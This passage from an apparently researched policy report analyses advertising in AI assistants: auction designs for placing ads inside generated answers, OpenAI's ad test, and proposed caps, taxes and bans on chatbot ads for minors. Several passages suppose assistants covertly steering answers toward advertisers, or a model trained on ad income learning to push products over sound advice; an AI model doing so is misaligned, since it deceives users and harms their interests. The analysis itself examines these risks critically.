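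Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's search rankings for more than 18 years, disputes the court's account. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, quotes him as saying that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse. He and the court could both be right. Someone who gets a poor result may search again and see another set of ads, so Google could earn as much from fewer tasks even though users are worse off.

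AI assistants seem to face stronger competition than Google's search engine did, and Zhang and colleagues argue that better rivals lead a provider to show fewer ads. They reason partly that an ad earns less if more users go elsewhere instead of reading the answer next to it. They also assume that competition increases the long-term advantage of ad-free answers. It might not, because a user who is likely to switch anyway is worth less to keep. If a new rival makes the mattress buyer twice as likely to leave over an ad but halves her value to $10, the ad still costs the provider 2 cents.

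In their own simulation, the best rule showed ad-free answers less often with strong rivals (84%) than with weak ones (86%). The gap is small, and the two markets had different mixes of users by the end, so the result doesn't disprove the argument, but it does show that competition needn't reduce ads by much.

Competition also works only if people know what they are comparing. Google once removed news from some users' search results without telling them, to find out how much news was worth to its business. A critic quoted by Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, objected that the test did not count people who would have gone elsewhere if they had known. A test of steered answers would have the same flaw. It could show no users leaving, but that could change once a journalist or a rival revealed the steering.

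Rivals have a reason to tell users about a competitor's ads. Zhang and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Anthropic bought Super Bowl commercials in February 2026 to attack OpenAI for selling ads in ChatGPT. Such a campaign can alert users to a practice they would have missed. It can also make them suspicious of honest answers, and they still have to trust the rival's claim that ads don't influence its own answers.

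### OpenAI's trust metrics

On 26 March 2026, about six weeks after its ad test began, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It also said that users rarely dismissed the ads, which were becoming more relevant. It called these results encouraging and said they supported expanding to more countries.

OpenAI didn't say what the trust metrics were, give any figures or describe a comparison group. "No impact" could mean that a large randomised experiment ruled out all but a tiny effect, or that the average answer to a survey question hadn't changed much. Few dismissals could mean that people liked the ads or had already learned to ignore them.

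If ChatGPT's users react as slowly as Pandora's listeners did, even a well-run experiment would have found little effect after six weeks. A trust metric also reflects only what users notice. The result is consistent with OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers, but it would have been the same if ads had steered answers without users noticing.

ChatGPT's growth doesn't show whether ads drive users away, either. OpenAI wrote in February that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and by August it had more than a billion weekly users. But OpenAI also lifted the cap on free text chats during those months, and the total might have grown faster without ads. Zappi's survey can't settle the question because it recorded only what people expected to do.

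Usage records could also be misleading about how ads affect subscriptions. When Pandora listeners were randomly assigned to hear more ads, more of them subscribed. But among listeners on the usual schedule, those who heard more ads per hour were less likely to subscribe. Advertisers target particular kinds of people, who may also differ in how likely they are to pay. Comparing ChatGPT users who saw many ads with those who saw few could be misleading for the same reason.

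OpenAI could get a much better answer by showing no ads to a random group of free users for well over a year, then publishing how many people in each group left, upgraded or asked fewer questions. The comparison would still miss any loss of trust in ChatGPT's answers that both groups shared, because users who saw no ads would read in the news that ChatGPT carries them.

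## Can an ad auction protect the quality of the answer?

Users seldom notice steered answers, so the risk of losing users does little to stop a provider from steering. A provider could build some protection into the auction that chooses its ads. Researchers have proposed about ten auctions for AI answers since 2023. Most do more to keep advertisers honest than to protect the quality of answers, but one makes ads compete with unsponsored content.

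All of these designs build on the ordinary search-ad auction. Suppose a national chain and a local shop both want to advertise to the mattress buyer beside a page of search results. The chain bids $4 per click and the local shop bids $3. The search engine expects 2% of people to click the chain's ad and 4% to click the local shop's. Showing the chain's ad is therefore worth 8 cents on average and the local shop's 12 cents, so the local shop wins. It pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is $2 per click, because 4% of $2 matches the chain's 8 cents.

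If a click is worth $3 to the local shop, it can't do better than bid $3. A lower bid wouldn't reduce its price, which depends on the chain's bid, and might lose it a profitable click. A higher bid could only win it extra clicks that cost more than they are worth. Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024) point out in *Sponsored Question Answering* that, with one ad on show, this is equivalent to a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays what its presence costs the other bidders. With several ads, truthful bidding is still the best strategy under the VCG rule, but not under the simpler rule that search engines made standard.

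The search engine can also set a reserve price, the minimum bid an ad needs to enter the auction. If the chain dropped out, a reserve of $1.50 would stop the local shop from getting its clicks for free. Sellers normally use reserves to raise revenue.

This auction gives users some protection, because people rarely click on irrelevant ads. The list of web pages also stays the same whichever shop wins.

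In a generated answer, the ad space and the text around it don't exist until the model writes them. The chance of a click depends on both the ad and its place in the answer. An ad for a bed frame, for example, may fit well after a paragraph on mattress sizes but badly after one on back pain. The ad can also change what the model writes next, so advertisers who bid for space in an answer are bidding partly for influence over it.

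### From single words to whole answers

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction that sells text one token at a time. Each advertiser supplies its own language model and a bid. At each step, the system averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by bid. Suppose an airline bids $3 and a resort bids $1. If the airline's model gives the airline's name a 90% chance of coming next and the resort's model gives it 10%, the combined chance is 70%. The auction is meant for space already set aside for advertising, which might hold a joint ad for a Hawaiian airline and a hotel, so there is no ad-free answer to protect.

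An advertiser that buys text word by word can't be sure how the sentence will end. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) gives the example of an airline that wins every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" but loses the next word, where its name would have gone. The advertiser also pays more as the answer gets longer.

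*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with an auction called LAMA. LAMA starts from the provider's ad-free model and, for each advertiser, raises the probability of tokens that lead toward answers the advertiser values. It updates each advertiser's chance of winning as the text is generated. At the end it draws one winner, and only that advertiser gets a link and pays. An advertiser must keep its reports consistent from token to token, so it can't wait for a favourable sentence and then change them. Few advertisers could work out these reports themselves, so in practice the provider's own model would do it for them.

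A provider could also sell whole passages. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) adapts a common technique in which a system fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model before it writes. Here the system fetches ads instead. For each passage, it holds a lottery in which an ad's chance of winning is proportional to its bid times its relevance, and the model then works the winner into the text. Separate lotteries for each passage brought in more revenue, while choosing several ads at once produced answers closer to ad-free ones. *LERA* (2026) adds a language-model check of the ads' relevance before the auction.

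*Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction for ad positions within the text. The auction uses a separate estimated click rate for each pairing of ad and position to find the best match between them. The provider can also rearrange the answer. In one version of the model, people read from top to bottom and stop once they click an ad, so the order affects how much the ads earn. The calculation doesn't reward an order that suits the reader, so the mattress buyer may get the advice on her back last even if she needs it first.

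Soumalias's team sells influence over the complete answer. Their system, MOSAIC, drafts a number of replies and picks one at random, using these weights:

weight of a reply = (its probability under the ad-free model) × exp(its total value to advertisers / τ)

The provider sets τ, and a higher τ gives the ad-free model's preferences more weight. Suppose there are two drafts, and the ad-free model would choose the unsponsored one 90% of the time and the sponsored one 10% of the time. If the sponsored draft is worth 3 to its advertiser, the user gets it 69% of the time when τ is 1 and 23% of the time when τ is 3. The researchers found that an ad-free model hardly ever names particular brands, so they had to give the drafting model descriptions of the advertisers to get enough sponsored drafts.

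In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) train the model itself to respond to bids. It takes the question, the ads and the bids as input and writes the answer in a single step. This requires little compute, but leaves no separate step at which anyone could see an ad enter the answer. Advertisers pay what they bid, because the payments that would make truthful bidding optimal take too much computation. They therefore maximise their profit by bidding less than a click is worth to them.

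### Making ads compete with unsponsored content

Mordo's team includes the user's benefit in the auction itself. The provider combines the ad-free answer with each ad, then scores each combined answer as the sum of its value to the user and the advertiser's bid. Suppose one combined answer is worth 6 to the user and carries a bid of 3, while another is worth 2 and carries a bid of 6. The first wins by 9 to 8. Its advertiser pays only 2, the lowest bid that would still have matched the rival's score, so an advertiser pays less when its ad does less damage to the answer.

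But the answer without any ad can't win. If it were worth 10 to the user, she would still get the one worth 6.

Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, close this gap by giving unsponsored content a place in the auction. For each passage, the model can draw on an ad or on unsponsored material, such as a Wikipedia page. Every source has a relevance score, which Han and Dai assume is proportional to the chance that a user clicks on it if it is an ad. They give the unsponsored material a value that rises with its own relevance, though each further gain in relevance adds less. An ad may enter only if it bids at least

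reserve price = value of the unsponsored content / relevance of the ad

The ad takes up space that the unsponsored content could have filled. Its expected value is its relevance times its value per click, so it justifies the space only if its expected value is at least that of the content it replaces.

Suppose the unsponsored content for the mattress buyer's question has a value of 0.6. A mattress shop's ad has a relevance of 0.30, so its reserve is 0.6/0.30 = $2. A car insurer's ad has a relevance of 0.05, so its reserve is 0.6/0.05 = $12. The shop bids $5, which is above its reserve, so its ad is shown. The insurer bids $8, which is below its reserve, so its ad isn't shown despite the higher bid. In Hajiaghayi's lottery, which can't choose unsponsored content, the insurer would win 21% of the time.

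Entry doesn't guarantee that the shop's ad will appear. Han and Dai rescale the relevance scores of the remaining sources so that they add up to 1, then give each source this chance of being the one the model uses:

xᵢ = qᵢ exp(sᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(sⱼ/λ)

Here q is a source's rescaled relevance. For an ad, the score s is its rescaled relevance times its bid. For unsponsored content, s is the content's value, rescaled in the same way. λ sets the size of a penalty for letting bids change the mix of sources. If the unsponsored content has a relevance of 0.65, relevance alone would give the shop's ad a 32% chance. The ad's bid raises this to 54% when λ is 1, but only to 36% when λ is 5.

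The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Han and Dai measure the distance from the mix of sources that relevance alone would produce. That mix already includes the shop's ad, so even a very large penalty would leave the ad with a 32% chance of appearing. MOSAIC and LAMA use the same kind of penalty but measure the distance from the ad-free model's replies.

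The shop pays only if a user clicks. Its reserve bid of $2 would have given it a 32% chance of appearing, and it pays for each further bit of probability, up to 54%, at the lowest bid that would have secured it. The average price is $2.64 per click. The shop does best by bidding its true value, because a higher bid would add chances that cost more than they are worth to it. When a passage can hold several ads, Han and Dai choose the combination with the highest total value and use VCG payments.

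The reserve provably admits exactly the ads that raise total welfare if an excluded ad's space goes to the unsponsored content. But the auction shares that space among everything left, including the other ads, so an ad that barely clears its reserve can lower total welfare by taking space from a better ad.

### What happened in the experiments

Han and Dai compared their auctions with three versions of Hajiaghayi's, using GPT-4 to write three-sentence answers. They ran each of four scenarios 100 times. In the first, a user asked what to visit in Hawaii, and five fictional companies wanted to advertise: an airline, a holiday-rental site, a restaurant app, a skincare brand and a phone-charger maker.

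For the opening sentence, the airline and the rental site each bid 3, above their reserves of about 2.7 and 2.5. The other three bid only 1 or 2, below their reserves of between 2.7 and 3.4, so they did not qualify. In Hajiaghayi's lottery, the skincare brand had about a 15% chance of winning that sentence. One sample answer from the lottery moved from local food to protecting your skin with the brand's products.

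| Version | Auction | Revenue per ad | Ads per answer | Revenue per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source per sentence, repeats allowed | With reserve | 1.64 | 2.15 | 3.53 |
| | Without | 1.13 | 3.00 | 3.39 |
| One source per sentence, no repeats | With reserve | 1.63 | 1.67 | 2.72 |
| | Without | 1.06 | 3.00 | 3.18 |
| All ads chosen at once | With reserve | 1.07 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| | Without | 0.88 | 3.00 | 2.64 |

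The last column is the product of the two before it. Han and Dai emphasise revenue per ad, which rose in all three versions, but a provider cares about revenue per answer, which fell in two of them. Across all four scenarios, revenue per answer fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 7% to 55%. A provider would therefore earn less by adopting the reserve unless better answers kept enough users from leaving.

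The new auctions also produced answers more similar to ad-free ones, as expected, since the older auctions had to put an ad in every sentence. A provider could have got some of this improvement just by limiting itself to two ads. Without a comparison to such a limit, we can't tell how much the reserve contributed.

The sample answer from the new single-source auction still contains a lot of advertising. The first of its three sentences promotes the rental site, the second promotes the airline, and the third describes palaces and museums. Han and Dai also instruct the model to connect the ad to the answer "very naturally" rather than add it at the end. Participants in Tang's chatbot experiment often failed to recognise ads written this way.

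The other three scenarios used a request for novels similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In one of them, the online bookshop had the most relevant ad but bid 1, while a coffee chain and a bulk retailer each bid 3. The reserve kept the bookshop out of the opening sentence and let the other two in. One sample answer suggested enjoying the novels with a cup of the chain's coffee. An advertiser can make up for low relevance with a higher bid, so the reserve blocks an irrelevant ad only if its bid is also too low.

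The relevance scores were also crude, because Han and Dai calculated them by comparing the wording of the ad with the context. For the request for novels, the bookshop scored 0.70, but a soft drink scored 0.53, the same as a tablet computer on which someone might read them. Advertisers write their own ads, so even if they bid truthfully, they could raise their scores by choosing the right words, whether or not the ad was accurate.

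### Writing the answer before choosing the ad

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by separating the answer from the auction. The model first writes a complete ad-free answer. The provider then places finished ads between its sentences or paragraphs, without changing the answer's wording or sentence order. The provider can check each ad for false claims in advance and label it clearly, whereas a model that writes the ad as it goes may invent something about the product.

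Advertisers don't see the conversation. They bid on broad genres such as hotels, airlines or electronics, and the provider estimates how well each genre fits each gap. In the paper's example, a user asks for travel advice. An electronics company bids 20, but its ad fits so poorly that the bid counts for only 5. A travel company's ad fits perfectly, so it wins the gap once its bids add up to more than 5, and it pays 5.

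To test whether a language model could judge how well a genre fits a gap, the researchers asked 36 people in China to rate 310 combinations. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the average human rating, about as good as the average of two people's ratings. The auction was also fast enough for a live chat. With 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps, it took about 1.25 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

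Under this design, the provider still can't leave an answer free of ads when none of them fits, because it fixes the number of ads beforehand and must insert exactly that many. The provider could add a reserve like Han and Dai's, so that an ad would enter a gap only if it was worth more than the harm from interrupting the reader. Neither team tested that combination.

Separating the two steps prevents a winning ad from changing the answer it appears in, but the provider's interest in ad income could still affect how it trains the model. Xu's team acknowledges that a provider paid for impressions or clicks might encourage longer conversations and distort the supposedly ad-free answer. A model trained to increase ad income might learn to tell people with sore backs to buy a mattress rather than exercise, because a mattress ad fits well after that advice. It could do this without knowing which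 shop would win the auction.

### Whose welfare does the auction maximise?

Many of these papers prove that an auction maximises "social welfare" or comes close to it. In several, that means only the gains of advertisers and the provider. Payments between them cancel out, so the total is what the ads are worth to advertisers. If a click is worth $3 to a mattress shop, it adds $3 to welfare, even if the buyer overpays by $200.

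| Design | What advertisers compete for | Gains in the auction's objective | What stands in for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues | Each token | Closeness to the text advertisers prefer | Nothing |
| Hajiaghayi and colleagues | A passage | Advertisers' | Nothing |
| Balseiro and colleagues | A position | Advertisers' and the provider's | Nothing |
| Xu and colleagues | A gap in a finished answer | Advertisers' and the provider's | Nothing, though the answer's text is fixed |
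| Liu and colleagues | Each token | The winning advertiser's | Closeness to the ad-free model |
| Soumalias and colleagues | The whole answer | Advertisers' | Closeness to the ad-free model |
| Zhao and colleagues | The whole answer | Advertisers' | Closeness to the original model, and penalties for breaking rules on ad insertion |
| Mordo and colleagues | The whole answer | The winning advertiser's and the user's | A value that the provider assigns to the answer |
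| Han and Dai | A passage | Advertisers' and that of unsponsored content | The relevance of the unsponsored content |

Hajiaghayi's team uses a logarithmic version of welfare, which balances efficiency against fairness between advertisers. This measure drops to zero if any ad has no chance of appearing, so the best auction by this standard must give even the least relevant ad some chance.

As a proxy for user welfare, closeness to an ad-free answer is better than nothing. It discourages the model from filling an answer with brand names, and the provider can calculate it without asking anyone. But it measures how much the text changes rather than how much the change matters to the user. A reply that leaves out the cheaper mattress may be almost identical to the ad-free answer, while one that mentions a product the user would love may be quite different.

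Scores from a language model or a set of grading rules also have problems. Liu's team tested LAMA on questions about workouts, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each topic. They reported the advertiser's value before and after a penalty for departing from the ad-free model, so the difference is the penalty. They also graded the quality of each answer.

| Method | Advertiser's value | Penalty for departing from the ad-free model | Quality score |
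|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-free text | 0.36 | 0 | 53.9 |
| MOSAIC | 0.56 | 0.12 | 60.4 |
| Ad edited into an ad-free answer | 0.40 | 0.23 | 66.5 |
| LAMA | 0.86 | 0.34 | 66.5 |

The ad-free text is the best answer by one measure of user benefit and the worst by the other. This is probably because the quality score covers how natural, accurate and unobtrusive the ad is, as well as how relevant and informative the answer is. An answer with no ad may therefore lose marks on the ad criteria. Liu's team concludes that LAMA preserves the quality of answers, but this score can't show whether users would have been better off without the ad.

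### Who decides what quality is worth?

A proof that an ad auction is incentive compatible covers only the advertisers' incentives, not whether the provider is honest with users. The provider chooses how much weight to give answer quality.

If the provider in the mattress example lowers the value of the unsponsored content from 0.6 to 0.3, the reserves fall to $1 and $6. The car insurer's bid of $8 now exceeds its $6 reserve, so an ad for car insurance can appear in an answer about mattresses. Both advertisers still do best by bidding truthfully, but the buyer cannot find out that the value has changed.

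Han and Dai changed this number in their experiments. To calculate the value of unsponsored content in the single-source auctions, they multiplied a function of its relevance by 2 in the first two scenarios, by 1.5 in the third and by 0.7 in the fourth, where advertisers bid less. With the multiplier still at 2, no ad would have qualified for the opening sentence in either of the last two scenarios. Lowering it made sense in an experiment meant to compare ads, but an unsponsored answer is just as useful to users when advertisers bid less. A provider with weak demand for its ads would be tempted to make the same adjustment.

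One suggestion is that providers could learn the value of unsponsored content from data on user behavior. This would be better than choosing a number by hand, but would still miss harms that users don't notice.

As far as Qiu and Mei could tell in May 2026, no live system openly auctioned space inside answers. Google and Microsoft fill the ad space around their answers from advertisers' existing campaigns. But companies that sell ads have studied auctions inside answers. Google researchers helped write the papers by Dütting's team on selling tokens, Hajiaghayi's team on selling passages and Balseiro's team on selling positions, and staff at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba wrote *LLM-Auction*.

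## Would capping, banning or taxing ads make users better off?

A government could cap the number of ads, ban them or tax ad revenue rather than rely on providers to restrain themselves. All three measures would reduce the number of ads that distort answers or make users doubt them. They would also reduce the revenue that makes free users worth serving, so the provider would redesign every plan, including those that never had ads.

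In the earlier example of keen and casual users, banning ads could help or hurt them. If the provider still offered a basic plan, the price of premium would fall from $26 to $23. If it dropped the basic plan, the casual user would lose her assistant and the price of premium would rise to $30.

### When a moderate cap works best

Ji and colleagues add a cap on the ad load to their menu model, where 1 means no limit and 0 means a ban. In their example, a full ad load removes 90% of an answer's usefulness (δ = 0.9). Ad income depends heavily on answer quality (λ = 0.5) and less on simply showing ads (r = 0.18).

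Total consumer surplus is about 0.032 with no limit on ads, 0.049 with a cap of 0.78 and 0.042 under a ban. The figures for individual users below are this report's own calculations from the same formulas.

| User's type | Effective quality: no limit | Cap of 0.78 | Ban | Surplus: no limit | Cap of 0.78 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.048 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.152 | 0.400 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
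| 1.0 (keenest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.165 | 0.205 | 0.250 |

With no cap, the provider gives the user at 0.4 a fairly capable assistant, with a quality of 0.48, but ads destroy 90% of that quality. Under the cap, each unit of quality brings in less ad income, so the provider cuts her quality to 0.33. But the ads now destroy only 70% of it, so she ends up with about twice as much useful service.

Her improved plan is also a better alternative for keener users, so the provider has to charge them less. The keenest user gets the same ad-free service, but its price falls from 0.835 to 0.795.

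As the government tightens the cap, ad income eventually becomes too small to justify serving the least keen users. At a cap of 0.25, users with keenness below about 0.42 get nothing useful, and total consumer surplus is about 0.041. Going from there to a complete ban raises the total again, though only slightly, because there is little ad-funded service left to lose and the plans in the middle of the menu keep improving.

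The cap gives users the most in total, but some would do better under other policies. The keenest users would prefer a ban, which lowers their price to 0.75, while users below about 0.16 do slightly better with no limit. The cap reduces the provider's profit from 0.233 to 0.188, a loss more than twice users' total gain. Ji and colleagues show that introducing a slight limit on ads can raise both profit and consumer surplus only if a full ad load destroys more than about 96% of an answer's usefulness.

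These numbers were chosen to prove that a moderate cap can be best, not to describe ChatGPT. A loss of 90% seems far too high for an ad in a labelled box below an answer it didn't influence.

### When a slightly tighter cap hurts

In other cases, the provider would gain so little from serving the least keen users that it gives them no useful service even with unlimited ads. In the model, this happens whenever λ is less than 1 − δ. A slight cap on ads then always lowers total consumer surplus.

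A cap on ads can lower total consumer surplus, as it does in the worked case from the discussion of menus (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15). Without a cap, the bottom quarter of users get nothing useful. The provider barely profits from serving users just above that cutoff, so a small loss of ad income is enough to make it stop. By the same formulas, a cap of 0.9 raises the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.30 and lowers total consumer surplus from 0.0345 to 0.0341. Users between 0.25 and 0.67 are worse off, and those above 0.67 are slightly better off.

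A complete ban instead raises total consumer surplus to 0.0417. But it takes away all useful service from the quarter of users between 0.25 and 0.5, and those between 0.5 and 0.67 also lose. Only the keenest third gain. A regulator who looked only at total consumer surplus would choose the ban, even though it hurts more people than it helps.

We don't know which of these cases real assistants resemble, and a regulator would also need a way to measure ad load. Ad boxes are easy to count, but the model's ad load includes anything commercial that makes the answer less useful. That covers favorable wording in a reply steered toward an advertiser, which nobody can count.

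### A 50% tax in the same model

A tax on ad revenue lets the provider show as many ads as it likes but makes each one less profitable. The following example is this report's calculation, not the paper's. It uses the same worked case and assumes that the government collects half of all ad revenue. Because the provider keeps only the other half, it acts as if λ were 0.1 and r were 0.075.

| | No tax | 50% tax |
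|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for useful service | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Cutoff for ad-free service | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Share of users on ad-free plans | 15% | 28% |
| Price of the best ad-free plan | 0.788 | 0.769 |
| Total consumer surplus | 0.0345 | 0.0354 |
| Provider's profit after tax | 0.144 | 0.108 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0.030 |

The tax moves one user in eight from a poor but useful plan to a useless one, and about as many from plans with ads to ad-free plans. The user at 0.4 keeps her plan, but its effective quality drops from 0.048 to 0.008. The user at 0.75 switches to an ad-free plan with twice the useful service, but she pays more than twice as much, so she is about as well off as before. Users between 0.25 and about 0.75 lose, and those above that range gain.

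These gains and losses nearly cancel out, so users as a group gain only 0.0009, while the government collects about 33 times as much. Whether users benefit therefore depends mostly on how it spends the money. If it returned the revenue to them in equal shares, even people who lost their useful plan would be better off, because each share would exceed what the plan was worth to them.

The calculation leaves out rival providers, harm that users fail to notice, changes in what advertisers pay, and the provider's fixed costs. If the fixed costs were 0.12, the provider could cover them without the tax but not with it, and everyone would lose the service.

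### The case for taxing digital ads

Economists proposed taxes like this for social media and search engines before ChatGPT carried ads. According to *Romer's Progressive Tax on Digital Advertising*, the Nobel-winning economist Paul Romer first suggested one in a 2019 newspaper article and developed it in a 2021 essay. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax* explains that his rate would be zero on the first $5 billion of a company's digital ad revenue and then rise in steps. He would tax revenue rather than profits because companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. The rising rate would give a very large company a reason to split up or to sell subscriptions instead of ads.

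Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, compare their proposed tax to "sin taxes" on products that damage people's health. They propose a flat 50% tax on digital ad revenue above $500 million, according to Cool Zone Media's *A Nobel Economist's Plan To Tax Digital Ads*. MIT Sloan reports that they prefer a tax to breaking up Meta because, after a breakup, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would each still make their money from ads and so have the same incentives as before.

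The two proposals would treat ChatGPT very differently. Its ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, below Romer's $5 billion threshold, so OpenAI would pay nothing under his tax. Under Acemoglu and Johnson's plan, OpenAI would owe up to $1.25 billion a year if revenue continued at that pace and all of it came from the United States. Romer's tax might help ChatGPT's ads grow, because it would fall on larger rivals such as Google and Meta.

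### If users misjudge ads

In Ji's model, users know what each plan is worth to them. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, drop this assumption. They model a platform that offers entertainment and shows ads for a product that suits some users and not others. The ads are informative, but they sometimes make an unsuitable product look suitable. "Sophisticated" users know how often this happens, while "naive" users underestimate it.

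Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mattress suits half of all buyers. Its ad makes it look right to 90% of the people it suits and to 60% of the people it doesn't. Out of 100 buyers, 45 get a correct good impression and 30 get a false one. A sophisticated buyer who likes what she sees puts the chance that the mattress suits her at 45 in 75, or 60%. A naive buyer thinks the ad fools only 10% of the people the mattress doesn't suit, so he puts his chance at 45 in 50, or 90%. If the right mattress is worth $1,000 and the wrong one is worth nothing, she would pay up to $600 and he would pay up to $900. Before the ad, both would have paid up to $500.

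The platform can earn a lot by showing ads to naive users, who don't mind seeing many ads because they overestimate how much they are learning. When the platform can offer several plans, it typically sells sophisticated users a subscription and directs naive users to a plan full of ads. The naive users buy too much, and their inflated demand leads the seller to raise its price, which sophisticated buyers also pay. In the simplest version, both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

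Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a flat tax on ad revenue improves welfare if the rate is high enough, because it pushes the platform toward subscriptions. They don't show that 50% is high enough, and they describe their policy analysis as qualitative. A better policy in the model would tax ads only above a certain ad load, and would subsidise the seller and the platform so that neither charged too much. It wouldn't ban ads, because people still learn something about the product from them.

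The two models differ on whether ads help the people who see the most of them. In Ji's worked example, users with useful, fully advertised plans gain from ads, and a tax hurts them. In Acemoglu's model, users on the ad-heavy plan are the ones the ads mislead.

Mistakes by users explain only part of this disagreement. In Acemoglu's model, the platform's content costs nothing to provide and its quality is fixed, so a tax can't make the service worse. In the main version, everyone also values the entertainment equally, so a subscription doesn't price anyone out. This removes the main benefit that ads have in Ji's model, where they fund service for people who would otherwise get none. An AI assistant is expensive to run, and its users differ greatly in what they can pay, so Acemoglu's model probably makes a tax on chatbot ads look better than it is. Ji's model has the opposite bias, because users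 in it see all the harm.

Whether these measures help users also depends on the type of ad. With ChatGPT's labelled ad boxes, users losing service seems a more serious worry than users being misled. Steered answers, like those in Salvi's book experiment, are closer to Acemoglu's model.

A cap on the number of ads would also probably not make each ad less manipulative. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when a platform can choose how persuasive its ads are, it always makes them as misleading as it can. They find that competition between platforms, too, may reduce the number of ads but not how manipulative each one is.

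In the model, naive users can become sophisticated after an ad disappoints them. This gives the platform less reason to rely on ads, because heavy advertising leaves fewer people it can mislead. Such learning helps less with steered answers, which users seldom recognise as ads.

### Who would pay the tax?

The provider would pay the tax, but others might bear part of the cost. Free users could get a weaker assistant, as in the example of the 50% tax. Advertisers could also pay more. In an auction, the price of an ad depends on rival bids, so the provider can't simply add the tax to the price. But it might show fewer ads, and advertisers competing for fewer places would bid up the price. They could then pass some of the increase on to their customers, including people who have never used the assistant.

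A tax on ads could also push people toward subscriptions, which they may like less. Simulations based on a field experiment on Facebook suggest that users mind paying money far more than seeing ads, and that an ad-funded service gives them more consumer surplus than a subscription service. But the simulations don't cover advice that is steered to favor advertisers.

A tax could also backfire if it defined advertising too narrowly. Suppose it covers ad boxes but not commissions on sales. A provider could then remove the box under the mattress buyer's answer and take 10% of the price of whatever she buys through the chat. She would see no ads, but the provider would have a stronger reason to steer her to an expensive mattress. A tax, cap or ban meant to protect users would need to cover commissions too.

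### Bans for minors and sensitive topics

Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to limiting chatbot ads for children than for everyone. On 25 March 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill that would ban chatbot ads to anyone under 18. The version that went to committee, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), would also prohibit a chatbot from recommending a product to a minor if a financial connection with the seller "materially affected" the weight or credibility of the recommendation. This rule would cover steering and commissions, which a ban on ad boxes would not.

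The rules would apply when a company knows that a user is a minor or when the circumstances fairly imply it. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them. Users couldn't sue under the bill because the committee removed that right, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reports that members approved the bill by voice vote on 5 August, with several amendments. The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it since. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the bill was expected to clash with a separate package of online safety bills that the House had already passed.

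State legislatures also have nearly 100 chatbot bills this year, with requirements that vary by state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape these laws to exempt some of their main products.

Critics of Markey's bill worry about its side effects. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Daly (2026) argues in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* that the bill would require companies to collect more data. A company that has to treat minors differently needs some way to recognise them. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that blanket bans can cut children off from useful tools and prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards.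 Ambrose's warning is a stronger argument against banning children from chatbots than against banning ads, since children can still use an assistant without ads.

OpenAI already follows a similar rule by choice. When it announced its ad test in February, OpenAI said it wouldn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. For ChatGPT, the ad ban in Markey's bill would mainly turn a company policy into a legal duty. A legal duty would still matter because OpenAI described these exclusions as applying during the test and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Its list of what "will always remain true" includes independent answers and private conversations, but not the exclusions.

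Narrow bans like these avoid much of the trade-off that makes a general ban risky. The usual argument for letting people choose a plan with ads, that they can weigh the ads against the price, is weakest for children and people in a mental health crisis. According to the bill's findings, many young users lack the skills to recognise covert advertising, and ads woven into chatbot replies would be harder to spot than traditional ones. That is plausible, but Tang and Salvi's experiments didn't test it on children. A narrow ban also takes away only part of the provider's ad revenue, so the provider has less reason to make the free plan worse for everyone.

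However, Ji's model suggests that a provider has less reason to give minors good answers if it can't earn ad money from them. It also has a reason to classify users of uncertain age as adults. The hope of winning future subscribers may offset the first problem, but the second needs outside checks on how well the provider estimates age.

Bans on ads to minors also don't protect adults who misjudge ads, and the effect of topic bans depends on which topics the provider counts as sensitive. A user who can't afford her brother's insulin has both a health problem and a money problem, and a payday lender's ad could seriously harm her, but debt isn't among the examples OpenAI gives of sensitive topics. If the mattress buyer mentions her bad back, however, her question is partly about health, and a strict rule would block a mattress ad she might have found useful.

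## Is paying to avoid ads a fair choice?

A government could regulate how people avoid ads without regulating the number of ads. The mattress buyer has a real choice about seeing ads if she can afford to avoid them, but not if the price is far beyond her means.

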